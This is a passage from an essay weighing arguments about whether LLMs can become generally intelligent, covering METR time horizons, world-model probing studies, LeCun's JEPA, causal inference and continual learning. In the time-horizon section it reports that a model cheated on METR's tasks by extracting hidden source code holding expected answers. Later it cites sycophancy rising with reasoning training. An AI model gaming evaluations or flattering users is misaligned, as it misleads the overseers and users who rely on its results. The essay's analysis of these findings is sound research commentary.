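The experiment shows that a per-step error rate need not limit the length of task that a model can complete, even a weak model. MAKER is a short program around an unchanged LLM, though a critic could still call it the redesign that LeCun said was necessary. A more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into steps. They leave open whether important problems can always be divided in this way.

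### Tasks measured in human hours

Ordinary work is rarely a list of identical moves. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, therefore measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on tasks that mostly involve software, machine learning or computer security. AI agents, models equipped with tools, then attempted the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon is therefore a measure of how hard a task the agent can manage rather than how long it can run.

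OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth partly to models becoming more reliable and partly to their adapting better to mistakes. LeCun's formula leaves out the ability to adapt to mistakes.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
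| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to much longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

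*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether these agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, as LeCun's formula would suggest. If they do, the horizon at 80% reliability should be 32% of the horizon at 50%, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 20 and 55 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a ratio of 36%. So the formula may be roughly right for agents even after they have corrected the errors they can. But the failure rate in the formula keeps falling, and it fell by a factor of more than six between o3 and Opus 4.6.

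Chance explains only some failures, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent fails a task every time, the task involves something it cannot yet do, and more attempts would not help.

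The exact horizons are less reliable than their growth. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. When METR released that suite, it acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was hard to measure for a different reason. The model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) put its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust.

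In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the scale itself. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

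A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. METR does not measure horizons at 99% success, which would require many more test tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

### Steps that nobody can check

Nearly all these results come from tasks that a program can score. Real work goes worse. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform in the companies' own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap probably reflects missing context or impossible requests rather than accumulated errors. When Epoch AI, a research group, tried six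 models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Compounding errors are hardest to stop when no test exposes a wrong step. METR (2026) observed Claude Mythos 5 making poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Such a choice triggers no error message, and the resulting work can be useless even if every later step is correct. Voting across several attempts will not help if most of them make the same poor choice.

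*The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that models sometimes spoil correct answers when prompted to reconsider, so asking a model to check its own work can add errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong. If the model fixes 8 of them but spoils 2% of the correct steps, about 22 errors remain. A proof checker or a good software test doesn't spoil correct steps, because it only reports whether the work passes.

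Where steps can be checked, or divided finely enough for a vote, small errors are a barrier only of degree, and overcoming it takes modest resources. For work that depends on judgement, nobody has shown that the error rate has a floor, but there is much less evidence that it is falling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

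## Does learning from text and recordings leave out something essential?

A model could avoid every error in a long task and still lack something its training left out. Several critics think that a system cannot learn what words refer to, what causes what, or how to pursue a goal by predicting what people have written or what a camera has recorded. If they are right, enlarging the network will not solve the problem, because the limit comes from the data or the training objective.

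### An octopus on the telegraph line

*Climbing towards NLU*, by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), gives the best-known version of the argument. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. By meaning they mean the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to get across with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much training data it has.

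In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can say "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

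Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice. Their training text covers bears and carpentry, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller say the amount of text makes no difference. They argue that people always have new things to say, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This overlooks the possibility that a system forms an internal model of what the messages are about, because that improves prediction, and works out its replies from the model.

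A second example is a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to say what a program will output. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, such as a line checking that add(2, 3) returns 5. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers equip it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary. A network predicts the end of such a line better if it computes the sum, so ordinary training already favours networks that work out what the code does. English text contains similar material, such as bills with totals.

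Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no example translations. They say that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. That exception protects their claim about meaning but makes it less relevant to AGI, because a system that translates accurately without grasping meaning, in their sense, can still do the intellectual task.

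"Climbing towards NLU" adds that children do not learn language from form (the text or sounds) alone. For instance, Dutch children who watch German television do not pick up German from it. But LLMs have learnt German from text, using far more of it than any child could read, so what children need is a poor guide to what a network needs.

The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did, because it applies to models that only predict text, and most leading models now train on captioned pictures too. Bender and Koller grant that adding data such as photographs could supply some meaning. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that students who read Bender and Koller's paper also work through the natural counter-arguments.

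### A board inside the network

Researchers can check whether a predictor forms a model of what its data describe. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello, which list only the squares where players put their pieces. The network was never given a board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Li and colleagues then used a probe, a small separate program trained to read a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. The probe could identify which squares were empty and whose pieces were on the others. When the researchers changed the numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position, which showed that it was using its internal representation of the board to make predictions.

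*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model in a way that fits such findings, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. This is a weaker requirement than predicting the results of actions. Other researchers have found comparable representations in networks trained on chess and mazes. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a network trained on worked solutions to puzzles. Its internal representation is organized by the groups of cells that the rules constrain together, rather than by individual cells.

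Othello transcripts don't include the board, so a model that learns to represent the board from them is a counterexample to the idea that a predictor of form can only memorise form. But such representations can be patchy. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and played White against them, choosing legal moves meant to provoke illegal replies. All 24 made illegal moves. One network, trained on ten million random games, eventually made an illegal move in 17% of games when White's moves were the network's own predictions, in 67% when White moved at random, and in 97% against the most effective adversary.

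In most of these networks, the representation of the board that a probe could read also did not affect the network's choice of move. But the probes read only the last layer, so they could have missed a representation in an earlier layer that did affect the move.

### Kepler without Newton

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The same law applies to tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would get from predicting orbits to Newton's law.

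Researchers trained a neural network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on a new task, to output the force on each planet. If the network had been using Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but the forces it produced were badly wrong. A program that searches for formulas to fit those forces found a different law for each sample of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to the forces predicted by a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

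Vafa and colleagues also gave three LLMs that are now old (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor. The models could certainly recite Newton's law, but that is a different ability from noticing that it applies.

Two follow-ups from 2026 change how to interpret this failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of it to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary code, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after 20 billion pieces of data, it had only a rough map of space, and it could not compute the force without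 accurate distances. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training, which taught the network to cope with its own errors.

The new network predicted well, but as Kepler would have. Probes could read the shape of the ellipse from it almost perfectly and the force less well. When the researchers let it see only the two latest positions, the force became readable almost perfectly instead. The equation of motion suggests why. Over a short time Δ*t*, a planet at position **r** moves approximately according to

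**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* Δ*t*² **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network that sees only two points has little to fit a curve to, so the direct way to predict the third is to compute the pull.

However, the version that saw a hundred positions made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured fitting Kepler's ellipses, even though the network was able to represent Newton's law. Liu and colleagues knew to try two positions because they already knew Newtonian mechanics, and someone looking for an unknown law would probably have kept the better predictor. More varied data might help. For example, a planet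 with two suns does not follow an ellipse, so a network that fits ellipses would predict its path badly.

In the second follow-up, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question the measurement. They repeated the orbit experiment but estimated the forces with a simple probe, without changing the network's weights. The probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, even in solar systems unlike those in training. After fine-tuning like that of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and the network lost information about speed and distance as it adapted to them.

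Both teams may be right. The network contained approximate information about force (the probe was off by about 25% on average) but did not use it on a new task. General intelligence also requires the ability to apply such information to new tasks.

Later work similarly reversed a finding about taxi routes. In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. The best one proposed legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its output was jumbled. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same network and found an accurate map. They set the network's internal representation of its position to a given intersection, fed in a turn, and checked which intersections became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%.

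The illegal turns came mostly from the network losing track of the taxi's position. Training rides began about nine moves from their destination, while test destinations were typically 32 moves away. On long rides, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers strengthened the true signal or removed the interfering ones, most of the illegal turns became much less likely. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a map without being able to navigate it reliably, so mistakes on unfamiliar routes do not show that the network failed to learn the map through prediction.

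### LeCun's alternative

LeCun thinks that text carries too little information about the physical world. In talks he has compared an LLM with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or about 10¹⁴. LeCun puts the text that trains a large LLM at about the same amount. The byte count overstates how much information vision provides, since one moment looks much like the next. Children who are blind from birth still become generally intelligent, but they touch things and move around, so their case does not show that text is enough.

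In an interview published as *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why training on video is harder than training on text. A language model can give a probability to each possible next piece of text, because there are only 100,000 or so. Even a picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions, too many to give each a probability. Much of the detail in the next frame of a video, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, can't be predicted from the earlier frames, so a network trained to minimise its average error on each dot blurs the possibilities together.

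LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Given a video of a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day, for example, JEPA predicts a summary of what comes next instead of the picture itself.

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the first part of the video into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. An encoder turns the later part into a second representation.
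3. Another network, the predictor, estimates the second representation from the first.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the estimate and the actual second representation.

If the first representation records that the ball is at 3 metres and moving at 2 metres a second, the predictor can put it at 5 metres one second later. Recording the leaves would only add to the error, so training favours an encoder that leaves them out. But an encoder could also make prediction perfect by turning every video into the same list of numbers, which would make the representations useless. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, developers can penalise representations of different videos for being too alike, or make the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first.

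A predictor used for planning must also take an action as input and estimate the resulting state. The system can then try many action sequences in the predictor and choose the one that ends closest to its goal. In 2025 Meta's V-JEPA 2, trained mostly on internet video, planned simple robot arm movements this way. LeCun says that a pure LLM does no such search, and that systems that generate many answers and pick the best do only a primitive version.

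LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as a $1 billion startup betting against the prevailing approach. LeCun therefore has a financial interest in the dispute. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but expects this to take a few conceptual breakthroughs.

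Some evidence supports LeCun's diagnosis. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models that take both pictures and text. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions but struggled with Newtonian physics, though only two of them were closed frontier models. The orbit experiment also fits LeCun's complaint that cutting the physical world into word-like pieces works badly, since Liu and colleagues got better results when they stopped doing this. But they still used a transformer trained to predict the next position, and did not need a JEPA.

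In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) agrees with LeCun that LLMs are insufficient but disagrees about what they lack. Chang compares an LLM to an ocean full of fish and says that a world model would only enlarge the ocean. Chang argues that LLMs lack a control layer that selects relevant knowledge, checks the reasoning and keeps track of earlier conclusions. The taxi network, which has an accurate map but tracks its own position poorly, is a small example of the problem Chang describes.

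### Seeing and doing

A system that only watches may also be unable to learn what causes what. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorted questions about causes into three layers, from lowest to highest. Seeing covers what we can infer about one event from another, doing covers what happens if somebody intervenes, and imagining covers what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that information from one layer is almost never enough to answer questions in a higher one.

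Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models. Such a model has background variables with given probabilities, and a function for every other variable that computes its value from the rest. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the fixed value *x* and leaves the other functions unchanged. The theorem states that the three layers remain distinct for almost all such models, meaning that some other model matches the original on everything in the lower layer but differs from it in a higher one. "Almost all" means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

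An invented example with 1,000 people shows how this happens. In model A, people toss a coin to decide whether to take a vitamin. The vitamin raises their chance of being healthy from 40% to 80%. In model B, the vitamin does nothing. Half the people look after themselves. They all take the vitamin and have an 80% chance of being healthy. The others don't take it and have a 40% chance.

| Expected number of healthy people | Model A | Model B |
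|---|---|---|
| Among the 500 who choose the vitamin | 400 | 400 |
| Among the 500 who do not | 200 | 200 |
| If all 1,000 have to take it | 800 | 600 |
| If nobody can take it | 400 | 600 |

An observer sees only the first two rows, which are identical. Watching a billion more people would make those figures more exact but would not show which model is right. Bareinboim and colleagues say that no amount of computation or data closes this gap, so the difference is one in kind.

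Even experiments leave some questions open. Suppose half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. A patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case but not in the second. Comparing the two groups' recovery rates can't show which case is real.

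The theorem applies less directly to LLMs because it concerns a learner that has only observations of the variables, whereas text also reports experiments. Suppose researchers give out the vitamin at random and write that 300 of the 500 people who got it were healthy, as were 300 of the 500 who didn't. Their report rules out model A. A network that learns to predict such reports learns the results of interventions, although it performed none. Text also explains mechanisms, and Bareinboim and colleagues show that partial knowledge of what affects what can make it possible to calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone.

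If nobody has done the relevant experiment and known mechanisms don't settle the matter, the system has to act to find out. LeCun gives the example of babies about eight months old, who throw their toys off a high chair and watch them fall. LLM agents can also act, at least on a computer. An agent intervenes when it changes one line of a program and runs it again. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning in the layer of doing.

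The theorem is a bigger problem for systems that learn only from video. A JEPA that doesn't take actions as input only observes, which is one reason LeCun wants a predictor that includes them. Even recorded actions may not be enough, because the person who acted may have had reasons that the recording leaves out, just as the people who chose the vitamin in model B were already healthier.

### Goals and feedback

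Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that a system should learn mainly from its own actions. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns to predict what will happen. Sutton does not count predicting the next word as a goal, because it does not aim to change anything in the world. Without a goal, he said, there is no right thing to do or say, and so nothing for feedback to correct. If a chatbot recommends a recipe and the cake collapses, the chatbot's weights stay the same. (That they stay the same after deployment is a separate objection, which more training beforehand would not answer.)

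Sutton's criticism of LLMs surprised many people because they had read his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a case for scaling them. The essay describes how AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into programs, and how general methods that used more computation later overtook those programs. Sutton wrote that two methods, search and learning, seem able to use unlimited computation. In 2025 he agreed that LLMs use a great deal of computation, but pointed out that they also depend on a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would repeat the pattern he described in the essay.

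The two arguments are more compatible than they first appear. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learnt only by playing against itself and beat that version 100 games to none. More computation can produce more games of self-play but not more human games. However, a short program can simulate Go perfectly and determine the winner, and nobody has such a program for cooking or diplomacy.

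Sutton's description fits a model trained only on text, but most leading models now also receive reinforcement learning. LeCun and Manyika distinguish answers that people have to rate from programs and proofs, which a computer can run or check. Reinforcement learning on programs and proofs gives the model what Sutton asks for, which is a goal, actions that have consequences, and a reward that depends on whether the program works, regardless of what a person would have written.

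Patel suggested that imitating people might at least be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that prior knowledge has to be about some truth, and that without a goal an LLM has no standard of truth. This requirement seems too strict. A network with random weights would hardly ever write a program that runs, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. One that has learnt to imitate programmers succeeds often enough to improve.

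Chang thinks reinforcement learning only rearranges the patterns LLMs already have. As evidence, Chang reports that sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, became more common as reasoning training intensified across OpenAI's GPT-5 models, reaching 11.4% for GPT-5.1. But sycophancy might equally come from rewards that failed to penalise it.

Sutton's objection still applies where the reward comes from human ratings. A model trained that way learns what raters approve of, and a rater who cannot tell that a bridge design is unsafe will reward it anyway. Waiting to see whether the bridge stands gives accurate feedback, but it takes years and is very expensive. The limit on models that combine prediction with reinforcement learning therefore depends on how much of human work developers can turn into tasks with reliable feedback, and at what cost.

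## Can a system that stops learning after training be generally intelligent?

Developers fix a model's weights before they release it, so it starts every conversation with the same weights, however good the feedback was during training. A person who takes up a new field keeps changing for months and eventually can easily read what made no sense in the first week. Mastering an unfamiliar field is itself an intellectual task that people can do. If general intelligence includes the ability to learn, a system that could do every familiar task but could never master a new field would not be generally intelligent.

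### Where a released model keeps what it learns

During a conversation, an LLM can use anything in its context window, including text it wrote itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls this in-context learning remarkable. A few examples can teach a model a writing style, a notation or the conventions of a program, often about as efficiently as they would teach a person. But the model's weights don't change, so it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. The article compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. Henry Molaison, who had this condition after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he almost certainly could not have retrained as a lawyer.

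*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Developers try to provide some of this by letting a model save notes to files and read them in later sessions. Since the weights never change, everything such a model has learnt in use is in the text. A fresh copy given the same text is immediately just as good, whereas a human beginner can't take over from an expert by reading the expert's notebooks.

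### Copying a learner without its learning

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubts that text can do the work of changing weights. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, starts from programs that plainly do learn continually. One is the deep Q network, which DeepMind introduced in 2013 and which learns Atari games by reinforcement learning, starting from random weights. For each situation *s* and possible move *a*, it estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect from then on. After a move that earns a reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′, it computes the error in its estimate:

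δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The maximum is over the possible next moves *a*′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the network estimated that a move would lead to 5 points, but the move scores 1 and the network now estimates 4.5 more. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 − 5 = 0.455, so the program adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for that move a little. Over millions of these updates, each building on the last, the network can go from random play to expert play and find strategies that nobody has shown it.

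Suppose a transformer trains to predict the moves of a deep Q network as that network improves at the game Breakout over a million updates. Byrnes calls this imitation learning, and the argument against it has five steps.

1. When the transformer's training ends, its weights stay fixed, whereas the deep Q network's weights would have gone on changing.
2. To keep imitating the network, the transformer must predict how it would play after millions more updates, including strategies that appear nowhere in the record.
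3. The only practical way to find out what those updates would produce is to carry them out.
4. The transformer would have to do this with the temporary numbers it computes as it reads, which pass through a fixed number of layers.
5. It will therefore reproduce the kind of play it has seen, but not the improvement.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator would succeed, because it would search through every possible program until it found the deep Q network's code, but no real computer can do that. If developers run the updates with ordinary code instead, the system does learn, but it is no longer imitating. Byrnes thinks an LLM can imitate a person as they are today, and as they would be after a month of introductory category theory, but not the process by which that person might spend years building a new field.

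A commenter under the post argued that the limitation comes from the transformer's design, not from imitation. In one forward pass, a transformer with *D* layers can make at most roughly *D* successive updates that each depend on the one before, however long its context, and reinforcement learning would not change that.

Some researchers report that transformers have learnt how to learn from records of another program's training. Byrnes suspects that they only picked up good strategies from the records, without learning how to learn. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game opponent, and then wins in two, has learnt the trick but has not become a better learner. A fair test would cut off the record while the other program is still playing badly and check whether the transformer overtakes it. One commenter offered a published graph as an example of this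 happening, then conceded having misread it.

Another commenter trained a small recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next, to imitate a rule for choosing among slot machines. The training records were 50 steps long, and the network kept learning successfully until step 100. This shows that a network can learn to imitate a learning rule when there is little to keep track of. The slot machine rule uses only the number of tries and the average payout for each machine, while a deep Q network has to adjust a very large number of weights.

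Byrnes says that letting the transformer write out its reasoning over 10,000 passes would make no difference. This is too strong as a claim about what is possible in principle, because a transformer that can write without limit can imitate any computer, so it could work through the updates in text. For a network with a million weights and a million updates, it would have to write about a trillion numbers, which would take more than 300 years at 100 numbers a second. Byrnes accepts that such imitation is possible but considers it irrelevant because nobody could use it. So for models that write, the argument shows only that this method is impractical, and someone could answer it by finding an approximation to the updates that takes far less computation.

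### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes also proposes training an LLM on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. The concepts build on one another, so a reader has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors make sense. A student learns while working through a textbook and can soon follow sentences that were gibberish before. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of the whole book again, in a few dozen layers, each time it writes a word. Any notes it writes only add to the text it does not understand.

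The best reply in the comments is also about how text can carry understanding forward. A model can put what its last layers work out on one pass into a sentence, such as an explanation of a matrix as a transformation of space, and its first layers can start from that sentence on the next pass. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such sentences. The commenter replied that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to itself, try several, and detect when one has not helped.

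This reply addresses the argument, because it is about whether a frozen model can acquire new concepts. Writing down each new order was enough for the five swapped objects, but whether any paragraph can do the same for matrices is an empirical question, and Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes's indirect evidence is that developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data and that LLMs struggle in unusual private codebases. Both facts fit the theory, but missing documentation would also explain the struggles with private code. Byrnes's remark that mathematicians had seen no useful new conceptual frameworks from LLMs predates the AI-written proofs of October 2026.

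Putting a whole text in a model's context may at least work better than having the model look things up. One commenter found that Claude learnt a book roughly as well as a person does when the full text was in its context, but was like someone who owns the book and hasn't read it when it could only consult the text.

### Ideas that nobody handed over

Changing the weights might not be enough either. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen argues that LLMs lack the process by which people form new concepts. He calls an idea "originary" if a person arrives at it instead of copying it, even if others had it before. Children work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it. An LLM takes most of its concepts from text, where people have already formed them,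 and Benson-Tilsen thinks it cannot rework them as a person would when they no longer fit. He expects this to hold even if developers keep training the model in the usual way after release.

His explanation is that mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out the false starts, the half-formed combinations of ideas and the small judgements that made them drop one line of thought for another. Training on the published text rewards a model for predicting the result, so the model gets little or no training in the process of discovery.

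Demski replied with an experiment in which an LLM trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen objected that the model had only attached a name to concepts it already had. That seems fair, since a model that can program already knows the parts of a simple function. Demski also expected models to need to invent abstractions in their chain of thought as they took on harder theorems. This answers Benson-Tilsen directly because it describes how an originary idea could arise. AI-written proofs are a natural place to look for such ideas.

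Demski's other main reply was that LLMs could speed up AI research without much creativity, by doing the laborious parts and leaving people free to think. A commenter under Byrnes's post similarly suggested that machine learning and statistics already have most of the concepts AI researchers need. That would make LLMs useful for finding a better method, but not generally intelligent.

### Ten attempts at the same board game

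When a commenter asked whether an agent that saves facts in a database counts as a continual learner, Byrnes answered with a hypothetical man from 30,000 BC named Grog, who is given a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser rangefinder. Grog cannot use the first entry he finds, which is about pulsed lasers and beam diameters. Written memory therefore answers the argument if it makes a model better at something it could not do before, but not if it only stores facts. Researchers began to measure this kind of improvement in 2026.

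In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the test takes an experienced player two to four hours to play through. The models could take notes, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert who had reached 20 of the 21 objectives.

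The way they played suggests why. Obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and can play for about 15 rounds a day. A player who moves at random loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. Even a strategy guide from an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble using good notes as well as writing them. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

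These results went out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing a model's score at the end of ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. In July, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Models with fixed weights can therefore learn by using notes and summaries of their context, and newer models do this better.

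The average score of leading models also rose above that of the median person after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Only 13 people completed the experiment, however, and a model can score high using skill it had from the start. Astra's jump in performance involved a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. The best human player also used the card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

Outside auditors concluded in July that the test probably underestimates what models can learn. Models filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and the auditors wanted the test to make models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is measuring.

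Other tests also give mixed results. *Continual Learning Bench* separates what a system learns on the job from what it could do beforehand. Its agents often drew too much from what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learnt, and dedicated memory systems did worse than leaving earlier experience in the context. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks of increasing difficulty in each of five fields. Doing them in order generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and field.

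In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa, who works on Continual Learning Bench, warned that a model can remember a fact without getting any better at later tasks. It is also hard to find tasks that are new to models trained on much of the internet. Byrnes makes the related point that someone who had read two billion lines of code, a century of reading day and night, might complete METR's eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything.

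### Changing the weights after release

Nothing in the design of a transformer prevents developers from training it again. One commenter under Byrnes's post suggested giving a model a context of ten million tokens (short pieces of text), about as much as a teacher says in a year, and training a new model every few months on data that includes the old one's successful work. Another proposed treating the series of models as the learner. ChatGPT has changed over the years in response to complaints and failures, although its developers did much of the work.

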